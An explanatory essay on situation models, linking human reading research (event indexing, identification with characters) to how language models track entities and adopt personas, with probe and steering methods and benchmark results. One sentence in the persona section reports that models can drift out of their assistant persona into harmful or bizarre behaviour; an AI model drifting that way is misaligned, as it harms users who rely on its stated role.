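# Situation models in language models and the adoption of personas implied by text

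## What is a situation model, and why ask whether a language model has one?

A situation model is a mental representation of the state of affairs that a text describes, including who is involved, where they are, what has happened and what they are trying to do. Psychologists use the term for what a reader retains after forgetting the exact wording. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting how text continues. Whether they form anything similar is partly a question about their inner workings, but it also matters for understanding how chatbots behave. Chatbots take on characters that a text only implies, and they drop characters that a user has explicitly given them. Both behaviors might have the same explanation if a language model represents the situation described, including who is speaking.

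Here is a short invented passage that breaks off before its last word:

> Mr Ortiz had been awake since three with his new hip. At six the nurse came round and asked him to rate the pain from zero to ten. The evening before, he had overheard the surgeon say that the ward would keep anyone above a four until Monday. His granddaughter was getting married on Saturday. "Oh," he said, "call it a

Most readers will expect a low number, perhaps a three. To get there, they have to infer several things the passage never states: that Mr Ortiz is in hospital after an operation, that his pain is probably bad, since it kept him awake, and that he would hate to miss the wedding. They also have to track who speaks next, because if the nurse were guessing at his pain herself, she might say seven. The answer also depends on what Mr Ortiz knows, which may differ from what the reader knows. If the surgeon had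 spoken in the corridor, out of his hearing, the reader would still know the rule, but Mr Ortiz would have no reason to understate his pain.

### The text and the situation

Until the early 1980s, many cognitive psychologists thought that understanding a text meant building and retrieving a memory of the text itself. In 1983, two books, one by Philip Johnson-Laird and one by Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch, proposed that readers represent the situation a text describes as well as the text itself. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, credit these books with the change in view.

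Graesser and Zwaan distinguish three levels. The surface code is the exact wording and syntax, which readers mostly remember only for the clause they are reading. The textbase holds what the sentences explicitly state, without their exact wording, plus a few inferences needed to connect them. The situation model represents what the text is about. For the hospital passage, the textbase includes the surgeon's rule and the date of the wedding, but not the fact that the two conflict.

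A reader can have a good textbase and still not understand the text. Kintsch and Rawson's example in *Comprehension* is a school text on the heart, which explains that blood flows down from the atria into the ventricles through valves that open one way, like trapdoors. Someone could recite this, and even report correctly that it concerns valves, without being able to work out how a heart functions. To do that, the reader must recall the layout of the chambers and combine it with what the text says. Kintsch and Rawson do not claim that the mind stores the levels separately, and we should not expect a language model to have a separate component for the situation either.

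A schema is a stereotype of a kind of situation, such as the usual sequence of events in a restaurant, whereas a situation model represents one particular situation. Zwaan and Radvansky's example of a situation model is one of lunch with K. at Chez Pierre on Thursday, October 14, 1997. Readers build situation models partly from schemas, so the two are easy to confuse in practice. In the schema for a ward round, a nurse asks about pain and the patient gives an honest number. Only a situation model of a particular ward round would include a patient's reason to lie. The distinction complicates testing language models, because they have processed more stock scenes than any human reader and could do well on many tests using schemas alone.

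In theory, a situation model covers time, place, cause, motive, and the people and objects involved. Zwaan and Radvansky complained that experimenters nearly always tested one of these at a time. Much of the work on language models is similarly narrow, and it often tests place because answers about where an object has ended up are easy to score.

### Language models, and ways of looking inside them

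*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a conditional probability distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). Given all the tokens so far (a token is a word or a piece of one), the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. To produce text, a program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

The context is all the text available to the model when it makes a prediction, including its own earlier output. Once the model has written "three", that word is part of the context for everything Mr Ortiz says afterwards.

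Developers first train a network on an enormous collection of documents, adjusting it to predict what comes next. This pre-training produces a base model, which can continue a recipe, a court judgment or the hospital passage. Post-training turns the base model into a chat assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the usual method. Developers supply dialogues between a user and an assistant, and adjust the network to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely.

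Nothing in this recipe refers to situations, but a model may learn to represent them anyway, because some words are very hard to predict otherwise. In *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding*, McClelland, Hill and colleagues (2020) describe a man who puts beer in a cooler and goes off to play volleyball. While he is away, someone takes the beer out. When he comes back thirsty and opens the cooler, he discovers that the beer is "gone". If the person had taken the ice instead, the beer would be "warm". The last word depends on that one earlier noun, however much text lies in between. A character's motives can also determine what comes next. Marks and colleagues gave a base model the start of a story in which Linda wants a job reference from David, who secretly wants the same job. The model continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. They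 think this continuation requires modelling what each character believes and wants.

That inference is plausible, but it does not follow from the output alone. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out that a lookup table could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe, and that it would be unhelpful to say such a table has a model of the game. The objection is weaker for stories, because nobody could store an entry for every possible story about a hip operation. But a language model could still rely on simpler shortcuts, and language models have made mistakes that a person picturing the scene would not make. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) quotes an example from 2022: "I doubt Michael baked a cake. It's in the oven." In 2020, McClelland and colleagues expected models trained on language alone to remain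 limited on tasks that depend on understanding situations. Models have improved a great deal since then, but researchers still disagreed in 2025 about how robust a situation model the current network design can support.

So researchers also look inside the network. As it processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Any information the network has extracted about Mr Ortiz by the time it predicts his answer must be somewhere in those numbers.

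A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. Researchers might collect passages in which the speaker is or isn't hiding pain, record the activations for each, and fit a weighted sum that tells the two sets apart. If the sum also works on new passages, the activations carry the information in an easily readable form. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. Li and colleagues describe the extreme case, a network whose activations fall into two parts, where one part contains a good world model and the output depends only on the other.

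Researchers can address this gap with a causal intervention, in which they change the activations partway through the computation and see whether the output changes. Steering is an intervention that adds a fixed direction to the activations. A common way to find the direction is to subtract the average activations for one set of examples from the average for a contrasting set. If adding a "hiding pain" direction made the model predict lower numbers for Mr Ortiz, that would be evidence that the direction influences the prediction, but it would not explain how. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that an intervention may disturb several features at once or work through an unintended route, and that a direction found on one task may fail on another.

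### Personas

A persona is the character whose words a model is producing, with its traits, knowledge and goals. In the hospital passage, the persona is the narrator until the quotation mark opens, and then Mr Ortiz. Marks and colleagues stress that a persona is a different type of thing from the network that generates it. We can sensibly say that David wants the job, and understand him, without making the much bigger claim that the network wants anything.

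A chat model's default persona is the Assistant, the helpful AI character that it plays when nobody has given it another role. An assigned persona is a role that an instruction in the context sets explicitly. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, told models to be characters such as the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, and they write the model's reply in round t of a conversation as

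rₜ = f(p, hₜ₋₁, uₜ)

where p is the instruction that assigns the persona, hₜ₋₁ is the history of all earlier messages and replies, and uₜ is the user's new message. Leaving p empty gives the baseline. The history gets longer with every round, while the instruction stays the same length.

Persona drift is movement during a conversation away from the default or assigned persona. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for models that slip out of the Assistant persona into harmful or bizarre behaviour. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models lost an assigned role and reverted to their default behaviour, which is movement towards the Assistant. The term is therefore uninformative unless the writer says which persona the model drifted from.

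A text can also imply a persona without any instruction to play one. The passage, for example, implies a grandfather who is determined to get to a wedding.

### Three links

The proposed explanation makes three linked claims. The first, the situation link, is that the model represents the situation its context describes. The second, the speaker link, is that this representation includes the person whose words come next and what that person knows and wants. The third, the output link, is that the representation of the speaker drives the words the model produces.

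In 2022, Andreas defended versions of the speaker link and the output link, in an early form of what others call the simulator account. For the speaker link, he argued that language models, while predicting words, sometimes infer "approximate, partial representations" of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the context, and of other agents mentioned in it. For the output link, he argued that these representations, once inferred, are causally linked to the prediction.

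Each link can hold without the next. A model might keep track of the ward, the surgeon's rule and the wedding but represent nothing about Mr Ortiz's state of mind, in which case it would naturally predict an honest seven. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) treats such tracking as a likely prerequisite for the harder task of attributing to a character beliefs that differ from the reader's own. A model that tracks the situation may still fail at that harder task. Or the model might clearly encode that Mr Ortiz wants to go home, in activations that a probe can read, and still predict whichever number most often follows "call it a" in its training data.

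A correct answer also doesn't show that a model has these links. If "three" is the most common number after that phrase, a model with none of them will give the same answer as an attentive reader.

### Five criteria

Something inside a language model counts as a situation model to the extent that it combines information across sentences, fills in what the text leaves unstated, updates as the text goes on, persists when the text is paraphrased, and affects the output.

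Integration means more than connecting each sentence to the one before. Zwaan and Radvansky quote a paragraph about two Danish fishmongers who come to blows. One of them, Anders, has a cousin in prison. Anders was living in Italy when the cousin was convicted. He has a wife, who lost her bathing cap, and her car is double-parked. Each sentence is linked to the one before, but the paragraph as a whole doesn't describe a situation. A reader of a news item about the American politician Lamar Alexander will see that "the former Tennessee governor", "he" and "a moderate candidate with new ideas" are all the same man, and will attach each new fact to him. Readers also use integration to work out Mr Ortiz's motive, since neither the rule nor the wedding gives him one on its own.

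The heart-valve reader failed to infer what the text left unstated. In a two-sentence example from McClelland and colleagues, John spreads jam on bread, and the knife had been dipped in poison. Readers conclude that there is now poison on the bread. In another example, from *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026), someone removes a key from a box that contained only the key, so the box is empty. The paper is about entity tracking, which means following where the things and people in a text are and what state they are in, as these change.

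Updating was part of the idea from the start. The 1983 definition by van Dijk and Kintsch, which Gernsbacher quotes, refers to the "activation, updating, and other uses" of a situation model. If Mr Ortiz's daughter rings at half past five to say that the wedding has moved to Tuesday, the expected number should go up.

The paraphrase criterion requires a situation model to stay the same when the wording changes but the situation does not, as when the surgeon says that nobody over a four goes home before Monday. The model should also shift when a small change of wording alters the situation. If "below" replaces "above" in the surgeon's rule, Mr Ortiz should now exaggerate his pain.

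The last criterion, effect on output, is the one that behaviour alone cannot settle, because it concerns what a particular internal representation does. It corresponds to the causal condition that Li and colleagues set for a world model. Their other conditions concern where the information comes from. A simple function must be able to compute the state of the world from the activations, an equally simple function must not be able to compute it from the input, and the required output must not trivially contain it. The condition on the input helps prevent overinterpretation of probe results. If the words "nurse" and "surgeon" are enough to identify a hospital, a probe that detects "this is a hospital" provides very little evidence of a world model. Their definition is more lenient in one respect, since it requires a representation of the current state but not a model of how actions change it.

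The same criteria apply to each link. We test the situation link by applying them to places, objects and events. The first four also test the speaker link when applied to the beliefs and aims of the person about to speak. In that case, the effect on output is the output link itself.

Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems will have at most "local" world models, which work for some kinds of text and fail for others. Drożdż and Heilbron point to evidence that people, too, routinely rely on shallow, "good-enough" reading without building a full situation model, so a language model that fails a test may be failing where many people would.

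## How do human readers model a situation, and do they take on a character's role?

Our expectations of a language model should depend partly on how people read. In 1983, van Dijk and Kintsch coined the term "situation model" and Johnson-Laird used the term "mental model". In a passage that Zwaan and Radvansky quote, Johnson-Laird gives the example of a football game. A model of the game needs to include a sequence of events at various places, the causal relations between them, and players who have intentions and must obey both physical laws and the rules of the game.

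The two books also changed the role of language in the theory by treating a sentence as instructions for building a representation of the situation it describes. This helps explain some findings that are hard to explain with a theory of text memory alone. College students who understood written stories well also tended to understand spoken stories (a correlation of .92) and stories told in pictures (.82). General ability or attentiveness might explain these correlations, but they less easily explain the results of a 1989 study in which schoolchildren recalled a text about a soccer match. Third-graders who knew the game well remembered 54% of the text's ideas, while seventh-graders who knew little about it remembered 42%. The younger children had weaker verbal skills but more knowledge from which to build a model of the situation.

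### The turtles on the log

The classic evidence for situation models predates the term. Bransford, Barclay and Franks (1972), in *Sentence memory*, played people sentences and later tested which ones they recognised. One sentence was "Three turtles rested on a floating log, and a fish swam beneath them." Another was the same but with "beside" instead of "on". In the test, the last word changed from "them" to "it", so that the fish swam beneath the log. People who had heard the "on" sentence often believed they had heard the altered version, while people who had heard the "beside" sentence rarely did.

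Memory for wording can't explain the difference, because the same pronoun changes in both cases. Memory for the textbase can't either. The "on" sentence contains two statements: the turtles are on the log, and the fish is beneath the turtles. The test sentence keeps the first statement and replaces the turtles with the log in the second. The same substitution happens in the "beside" sentence, so someone who compared the statements one by one should be equally easy to fool in both cases.

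The two cases differ only in whether the turtles are on the log or beside it. If they are on the log, a fish beneath them is also beneath the log, so the altered sentence, which places the fish beneath the log, describes the same scene. If they are beside the log, the altered sentence describes a different scene. People confused sentences that described the same scene, which suggests that they had stored the scene.

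The finding by Bransford and colleagues has proved less robust than its fame suggests. Jahn (2004), in *Three turtles in danger*, ran four experiments with the same method. In the first, the original effect appeared only when the text signalled that the spatial relations had causal consequences. In the later ones, participants had to make a judgement that depended on those consequences, and Jahn found that they built spatial models without being told to, more reliably when the sentences were easy to understand. In 2025, Rachev repeated the original experiment in Bulgarian and, unlike Bransford and colleagues, found no significant interaction between the type of sentence heard and the type of sentence tested. However, the replication atlas that lists this result classes it as uninformative.

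Other methods do detect spatial representations. In a 1987 study by Glenberg, Meyer and Lindem, readers learned that John either put on or took off his sweatshirt before going jogging. Two sentences later, they were slower to recognise the word "sweatshirt" if he had taken it off, even though the word was equally far back in the text. But Zwaan and Radvansky concluded from research up to 1998 that there was no strong evidence that readers track space without being asked to. This matters for tests of the situation link that involve working out where an object has ended up, because human readers often don't track this unless it affects the story.

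### Five dimensions

If readers don't represent everything, a theory has to explain what they do represent and how they connect it. The event-indexing model is the best-known attempt. It treats events as the basic units of a situation model. Each new clause describes an event, and the reader compares this event with those already in mind on five dimensions:

| Dimension | What makes two events overlap |
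|---|---|
| Time | They happen in the same time frame |
| Space | They happen in the same place |
| Protagonist | They involve the same person or object |
| Causation | One brings about the other |
| Intention | They belong to the same goal or plan |

*Situation models, mental simulations, and abstract concepts in discourse comprehension* (Zwaan, 2015) describes the simplest form of the model, in which the five dimensions count equally and their effects add up. This version predicts that the more dimensions on which a new event overlaps with the current events, the faster people will read the clause describing it and the more strongly they will connect the events in memory. Several experiments supported both predictions, even after the researchers controlled for how many words and concepts neighbouring clauses shared. *The Construction of Situation Models in Narrative Comprehension*, which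 introduced the model, tested the memory prediction by having people group verbs from stories they had read.

We can apply this to Mr Ortiz, the hospital patient who wants to be home for his granddaughter's wedding. The sentence about the wedding has almost no overlap with the one before it, about the surgeon's rule. The time is different, the place is presumably different, and the text doesn't say that either event affects the other. We would expect readers to slow down there, and the easiest way for them to connect the two sentences is to infer that Mr Ortiz wants to attend.

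Readers judge what is still relevant differently for each dimension. They connect a new event in time to the most recent one, but they connect it in intention to whatever goal is still open, however long ago the text mentioned it. In Zwaan and Radvansky's example, a student called Peter takes the elevator to see his professor about a draft. If he stops to chat with a classmate on the way, readers keep the visit in mind until he makes it or gives it up.

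Garrod and Sanford found that readers also keep information about a character more accessible when the character is introduced by name, such as Peter, than by role, such as "the professor". Wording can therefore affect whose circumstances a reader has in mind, even without an explicit instruction to pay attention to that person.

### Revising the model or starting again

According to the event-indexing model, readers revise only the dimensions of their situation model that have changed. If a character walks from the kitchen into the garden, for example, they update her location, while her name and plans remain easy to recall.

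Event segmentation theory gives a different account, described in *Tracking the Impact of Age and Dimensional Shifts on Situation Model Updating* (Campos-Rojas and Ibáñez-Orellana, 2025). According to the theory, readers constantly predict what will happen next and keep their current model while the predictions succeed. When the predictions fail, readers perceive a boundary between events, close the old model and build a new one. Everything in the old model, including facts that are still true, then becomes harder to reach because readers have to retrieve it from long-term memory.

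It is hard to distinguish the two theories by reading times alone, since both predict that people slow down when the situation changes. A better test is to ask readers about something that did not change. Bailey and Zacks had 37 younger and 40 older adults read stories in which the place or the characters sometimes shifted. After a shift, older adults took longer to recognise phrases about the dimension that had stayed the same, which suggested that they were rebuilding the whole model while the younger adults revised part of it. However, neither group slowed down significantly on the sentences that contained the shifts, as both theories predict they should.

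Campos-Rojas and Ibáñez-Orellana suspected that the method explained the earlier result, because participants had seen one sentence at a time and could not look back. They translated the stories into Spanish and tracked the eye movements of 42 younger and 40 older Chilean adults. This time, readers did spend longer on sentences that introduced a new place or character. Those sentences averaged about 97 characters, against 76 for sentences without a shift, so the comparison depends on correcting for length. The age difference in updating did not reappear. Younger adults recognised phrases better with or without a shift.

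The clearest evidence that people use both kinds of updating comes from picture stories. Researchers have extended the idea of a situation model to these stories, as well as to films and everyday events, according to the review *From Words to Worlds*. In *Construction or updating?*, Brich, Papenmeier and colleagues (2024) cut wordless children's books into clips of six pictures and showed them to 80 students, one of whom they later excluded. In half the clips, they replaced one important picture with a blank. The next picture either continued the story or came from a different clip. If viewers were revising their existing model, they should need time to fill the gap left by the blank, whereas the gap would no longer matter if they were starting a new model.

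The results fit this reasoning. When the story continued, people looked longer at the picture after a blank (adjusted p < .001). When a new event began, they looked longer still, but the blank made no significant difference (adjusted p = .743). The interaction between the two factors was also significant (χ²(1) = 14.31, p < .001). But the new event was unrelated to the old one, and a break that severe would make almost any reader start again. The results don't show whether a smaller change, such as a character walking into the garden, would be enough.

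### Shallow reading

These theories describe what careful readers can do, but in practice people often build less detailed models of a situation. Zwaan gives the example of a high jumper who jumps over a bar and injures his neck. Asked how he injured it, someone who knows nothing about sport can answer, "By jumping over a bar." Someone who has watched the high jump will picture the athlete going over backwards and landing on his neck, and will understand why the jump caused the injury. Both readers can answer the question, so it can't be used to distinguish them, yet psychologists often use questions of this kind in experiments.

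How much of a situation people model also depends on why they are reading. Singer and Halldorson had participants read that Terry was unhappy with either his dental health or his dental bill, and that he phoned the dentist. People reading normally were quicker to answer whether dentists require appointments after the dental health version, presumably because they had inferred why he was phoning. The difference disappeared when the experimenters asked people to proofread the sentences instead. Zwaan and Radvansky interpret the proofreading result as language processing without a situation model, which they do not count as comprehension.

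What type of text people think they are reading also affects how they read it. In experiments Zwaan published in 1994, people who thought a text came from a newspaper read it faster than people who thought it came from a novel. They also remembered the events and their order better, but the exact wording less well. This may be because people read facts differently from fiction, but newspapers and novels also differ in style and in why people read them.

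Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017), in *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, separated these explanations. They gave Dutch volunteers online a short story and told them either that it was based on true events or that it was fictional, with no mention of newspapers or novels. They measured reading behaviour, absorption in the story, liking and memory for events. They found no evidence that the label made a difference, and with a final sample of 1,742 they would probably have detected a large effect. They suggest that the earlier results came from the reading goals people associate with newspapers and literature, and that believing a story is true or invented has little effect by itself.

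### Pictures or symbols

Psychologists also disagree about what a situation model is made of. Kintsch's construction-integration model is the version of the theory that is easiest to turn into a computer program. It represents a text as a network of propositions, which are simple statements that are linked when they mention the same thing. Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues used it in *Sentence Memory* (1990) to explain how people recognise sentences from a text they have read. Critics ask what gives the symbols in such a network their meaning. Zwaan recalls a reviewer who complained in 1999 that the events in the event-indexing model were "just empty nodes".

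The rival view, which draws on the work of the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, is that readers partly re-create what it would be like to see, hear or do the things described. Stanfield, Zwaan and Yaxley tested this with sentences that imply an object's shape without stating it. For example, an egg in a carton is whole, while an egg in a skillet is probably fried. After each sentence, participants saw a picture of an object and said whether the sentence had mentioned it. They recognised the egg faster when the picture matched the shape the sentence implied. Later direct replications reproduced the effect.

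The result shows that readers go beyond the stated content, but it is weaker evidence that they do so in images. Readers could instead be inferring one more proposition, "the egg is whole", which speeds up their response to the matching picture. Zwaan now argues that readers can use both kinds of representation. In his account, words first activate symbolic representations, which activate sensory and motor ones to a degree that depends on the context, and the two kinds then influence each other. He also argues that a shallow symbolic representation is sometimes all a reader needs.

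None of the five criteria for a situation model requires sensory imagery, and a network of symbols could meet them all, so a language model isn't ruled out just because it was trained only on text.

### Taking a character's side

A reader who represents the people in a story may also adopt the point of view of one of them, which psychologists call identification. *Empowering Stories* (Isberner, Richter and colleagues, 2018) uses a definition in which readers who identify with a character adopt the character's goals and react emotionally to events according to how they affect those goals. *Changing Beliefs and Behavior Through Experience-Taking* (Kaufman and Libby) goes further, using the term experience-taking for cases where readers, without instruction, assume a character's identity and simulate the character's thoughts, feelings and traits as if they were their own.

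Readers identify more easily with characters they like and, in some experiments, with characters who resemble them. But a writer can override these preferences by choosing whose thoughts to report. *Evoking and Measuring Identification with Narrative Characters* (van Krieken, Hoeken and Sanders, 2017) describes a study in which law students read about a murderer's lawyer and the victim's widow. The students identified more with the lawyer, who was more like them, but when the story took the widow's viewpoint, they identified more with her. In another study, students identified more with a character who wanted to raise tuition fees than with one who opposed the increase, as long as the story took the supporter's point of view.

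This is the closest human parallel to a persona that a text implies but never assigns. The story's viewpoint was enough to make the law students side with the widow without being told to. Language models may not respond to viewpoint in the same way, but the finding shows that ordinary text carries usable signals about whose perspective to take.

Pronouns are among the simplest of these signals. People respond faster to a picture from the slicer's viewpoint after hearing "I am slicing a tomato", and to one from an onlooker's viewpoint after "he is slicing a tomato". Sentences with "you" most consistently shift people into the actor's position, while "I" can lead to either viewpoint, depending on the context.

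Across a whole story, the effects are more modest. For *Taking Perspective*, Hartung, Burke and colleagues (2016) took eight published Dutch short stories, half in the first person and half in the third, and switched the pronouns to make a second version of each. They analysed data from 52 readers, who each read stories of both kinds. Readers reported more immersion in the "I" versions, especially more vivid imagery and a stronger sense of entering the story world. Their skin conductance, a measure of bodily arousal, tentatively suggested more arousal with "he" and "she". Liking did not differ between the versions. In the much larger study of fact and fiction labels, Hartung and colleagues again found that telling a story in the first or third person had only partial effects on perspective-taking and the experience of reading.

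Most of these results come from questionnaires that people fill in after reading. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that identification rises and falls during a story, which a single rating at the end cannot capture. Readers may also be reporting how much they sympathised with a character, which is easier than recalling whether they briefly thought as that character.

### Do readers take on traits?

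The experiments on traits test whether readers become a little more like a story's characters, by having people answer questions about themselves after the story ends. Such a change would go beyond the output link, whose human equivalent would be answering a question on Mr Ortiz's behalf.

In early research, people who read about vampires or wizards came to see themselves as more like the group they had read about. In a study by Appel, people who read about a stupid soccer hooligan then did worse on a knowledge test than people who read a control story.

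Isberner and colleagues tested whether strong characters make people feel more capable. The 77 participants read or watched three stories, featuring either the assertive heroines of *Pocahontas*, *Merida* and *Beauty and the Beast* or passive scenes from *Cinderella*, *Rapunzel* and *Snow White*. They rated their general ability to cope with difficulties on a seven-point scale at least a week before the stories and again straight afterwards.

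On average, the type of heroine had no significant effect. The researchers had predicted an effect mainly among people deeply absorbed in the stories, a state psychologists call transportation. The interaction between heroine type and transportation fell just short of significance (p = .068, partial η² = .048, or about 5% of the variation not explained by other factors). Among highly transported participants, ratings rose by 0.33 points after stories with strong heroines and fell by 0.05 after stories with weak ones (p = .023, partial η² = .072). The difference was not significant among participants who were barely transported. How strongly people identified with the heroines did not significantly change the effect (p = .187).

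Even the positive result looks fragile. Highly transported participants in the strong-heroine group started at an estimated 4.82, against 5.09 in the other group, and finished at 5.15, against 5.04. Most of the difference in change therefore reflects the gap in their starting scores, and people who start with low scores tend to score closer to the average the second time anyway.

In a second experiment, Isberner and colleagues gave 56 people either a favourable or an unfavourable review of a film about overcoming adversity, then showed them all the film. The favourable review led to a more positive change in people's beliefs about their control over their lives, which was explained in a statistical analysis by greater transportation and identification. This is better evidence that involvement matters, but because transportation and identification increased together, we can't tell whether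 the change came from taking the hero's role or simply from being caught up in the film.

Readers can also move away from a character. Krause and Weber (2018), in *Lift Me Up by Looking Down*, call a shift towards the character assimilation and a shift away contrast. Which one occurs should depend on a quick judgement of similarity. If a character seems similar to us, we think of ways we are alike. If the character seems different, we think of the differences and may feel better about ourselves by comparison. In an earlier experiment that they cite, lonely older people felt better after watching a portrayal of an unhappy, isolated old man.

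Krause and Weber tried to produce both assimilation and contrast with one story. They wrote about a trainee teacher who parties, struggles with a psychology course and fails an exam that most of the psychology students pass. The readers were 164 psychology students. Before the story, some saw a review that praised it as gripping, some saw one that called it strange and unimpressive, and some saw no review. Krause and Weber expected readers who were drawn in to assimilate to the teacher and spend less time on anagrams afterwards, and readers who kept their distance to contrast themselves with the teacher and work longer. A second experiment, with 79 readers, compared a first-person with a third-person narrator.

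Neither the reviews nor the narrator affected how involved readers became in the story or how much they took on the character's experience. The more involved readers were expected to imitate the lazy student, but they persisted longer with the anagrams. Because the manipulations failed, this is only a correlation. People who concentrate on a story may also concentrate on anagrams, although the pattern held after controlling for conscientiousness.

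The failure of the narrator manipulation also suggests a narrower reading of an earlier result. Kaufman and Libby found more experience-taking with a first-person narrator, but in the comparison that Krause and Weber describe, that narrator also belonged to the reader's own group, while the third-person protagonist did not. Group membership may explain much of the difference.

*Exposure to stereotype-relevant stories shapes children's implicit gender stereotypes* also reports a null result. Children heard stories that fitted gender stereotypes, contradicted them or did neither. The type of story had no significant effect on a test of how closely the children associated themselves with maths (η² = .007, p = .363). Together, these experiments give much stronger evidence that readers readily adopt a character's viewpoint while a story lasts than that they adopt the character's traits. Any change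 in how readers see themselves seems to be small, and it depends on how involved they become and whom they compare themselves with.

### Knowing more than the character

Readers can take a character's side and want what the character wants while still keeping in mind things the character doesn't know. Isberner and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that readers' understanding of a story does not become fully limited to the perspective of the character they identify with.

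Suspense often depends on readers knowing what will happen before the character does. In one experiment that van Krieken and colleagues describe, researchers increased people's sense of being present in a story by telling them about a future event, and separately increased identification by making the character more sympathetic. The two manipulations worked independently, so knowing about the event did not stop people from identifying with a character who had not yet experienced it.

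A situation model that can support this must record what each character knows, as well as what is true. Psychologists test for this with false-belief tasks, which check whether a reader understands that a character believes something untrue. The model must also track what a character doesn't know. If Mr Ortiz had never heard the surgeon's rule, a reader who badly wants him to get to the wedding would still expect him to answer "seven" honestly, and would wince when he did.

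## How well do language models keep track of what a text describes?

The situation link is the claim that a language model represents the situation its context describes. Early evidence on this claim was discouraging. If a text says "Arthur doesn't own a dog", the next sentence can't be "The dog follows him everywhere", because there is no dog. Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, tested whether the predictions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, reflected this constraint.

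When each sentence mentioned only one object, GPT-2 XL and GPT-3 mostly distinguished objects that existed from objects that didn't. Both models gave a follow-up about the dog relatively more probability after "John owns a dog" than after "John doesn't own a dog". But a model could pass this test just by learning that vague remarks such as "it's not a big deal" often follow a negation, so Schuster and Linzen put two objects in each sentence. If Mary found a shirt at the store but didn't find a hat, "The shirt is blue" is a sensible continuation and "The hat is blue" isn't. People chose the sensible continuation almost every time. GPT-3 did better than chance, but its choices changed when the objects or clauses swapped places. When the models wrote the next sentence, 22.3% of GPT-2 XL's continuations and 21.1% of GPT-3's referred to the object that didn't exist. For example, after a sentence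 in which Chris failed to knit a bag, GPT-3 wrote, "The bag is not stuffed."

### Objects in boxes

A situation model also has to change as the text goes on. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, tested this with texts about seven numbered boxes, each holding up to three objects. Each text lists what is in every box and then describes up to twelve changes, in which someone puts objects in a box, takes them out or moves them to another box. It ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "Box 2 contains", for the model to complete. The answer is correct only if it names every object in the box and nothing else.

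The contents are random because in ordinary texts a model might rely on familiar patterns, such as eggs usually ending up in a bowl, instead of tracking what happens. Kim and Schuster also separated the results by how many changes had affected the box, because the model can copy the opening description if the box is untouched.

GPT-3 and Google's Flan-T5 did little more than that. GPT-3.5 did better, and its strongest version still gave the full contents of a box correctly more than a quarter of the time after seven changes to that box. Its accuracy fell only slightly when the test used different words from the worked examples in the prompt, with "Container A" for "Box 1" and "pick up" for "move", which is some evidence that it meets the paraphrase criterion.

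The GPT-3.5 models, unlike the GPT-3 models, had trained on a great deal of computer code. Kim and Schuster suggested that this made the difference, since writing correct code requires keeping track of the values of variables. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested the idea by comparing open models with versions that had received extra training on code. The code versions of the larger Llama 2 models did clearly better, while the smallest gained little. Extra training on mathematics gave no consistent benefit. The best model, a Code Llama with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), scored 64.9% on boxes whose contents had changed at least once. An older Llama with 7 billion parameters scored 98% on unchanged boxes and 4% on the others.

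### Tidying a room

By 2024, then, tracking seemed to require billions of parameters and a lot of code. Drożdż and Heilbron suspected that the boxes task was to blame, because following it is more like running a program than reading. They wrote templates for short stories in which someone tidies a room, at five levels of complexity. The simplest has one object and one place, and the most complex has four objects and four places. In a story from the fourth level, the locations change like this:

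| Event | Pen | Coin | Wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia puts a pen in the box | box | | |
| She notices a coin in the drawer | box | drawer | |
| She moves the coin to the basket, where she finds a wallet | box | basket | basket |
| She puts the wallet in the box | box | basket | box |

Mia then stretches, and the question is where the coin is. The answer is the basket, although the story mentions the box more recently and more often.

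Drożdż and Heilbron asked about locations in two ways. In the explicit version, the reader completes a sentence such as "The coin is in the". In the implicit version, people choose between two continuations of the story. In the correct one, the character later takes the object from where it really is, and in the other she takes it from somewhere else. A model passes if it gives the correct continuation c⁺ more probability than the incorrect one c⁻ after the story s:

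log P(c⁺ | s) > log P(c⁻ | s)

This makes it possible to test base models, which have had no training in answering questions.

The 48 human participants worked on the first four levels, with 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. Even after the researchers excluded anyone who scored below 50% on a task, people averaged only 75.3% on the explicit questions and 79.3% on the implicit ones. Each extra level cut the odds of a correct answer by about 32%. Accuracy did not vary significantly with how recently the story had mentioned the object, so the difficulty seems to come from the number of things to track.

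On the implicit questions, the Pythia family of base models improved from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, and reached human-level accuracy at 410 million. Complexity also lowered accuracy in the Pythia and OLMo 2 families, though generally by less in larger models. Across the five levels of complexity, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points for the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters and by 7 points for the one with 13 billion. Contrary to the trend, the 32-billion-parameter base model did worse than the 13-billion one, which Drożdż and Heilbron tentatively attribute to changes in how its developers trained it. Two models from 2024 with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, were close to perfect at all five levels.

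To check that the models weren't relying on where objects usually go, Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the keys and postcards with invented words such as "kel" and "pothlard", or with things that aren't kept in drawers, such as a volcano or justice. The models assigned the stories with invented words probabilities at least 10¹⁷ times lower than the originals, but accuracy stayed within three percentage points. This is good evidence that models don't pass such tests using only schemas.

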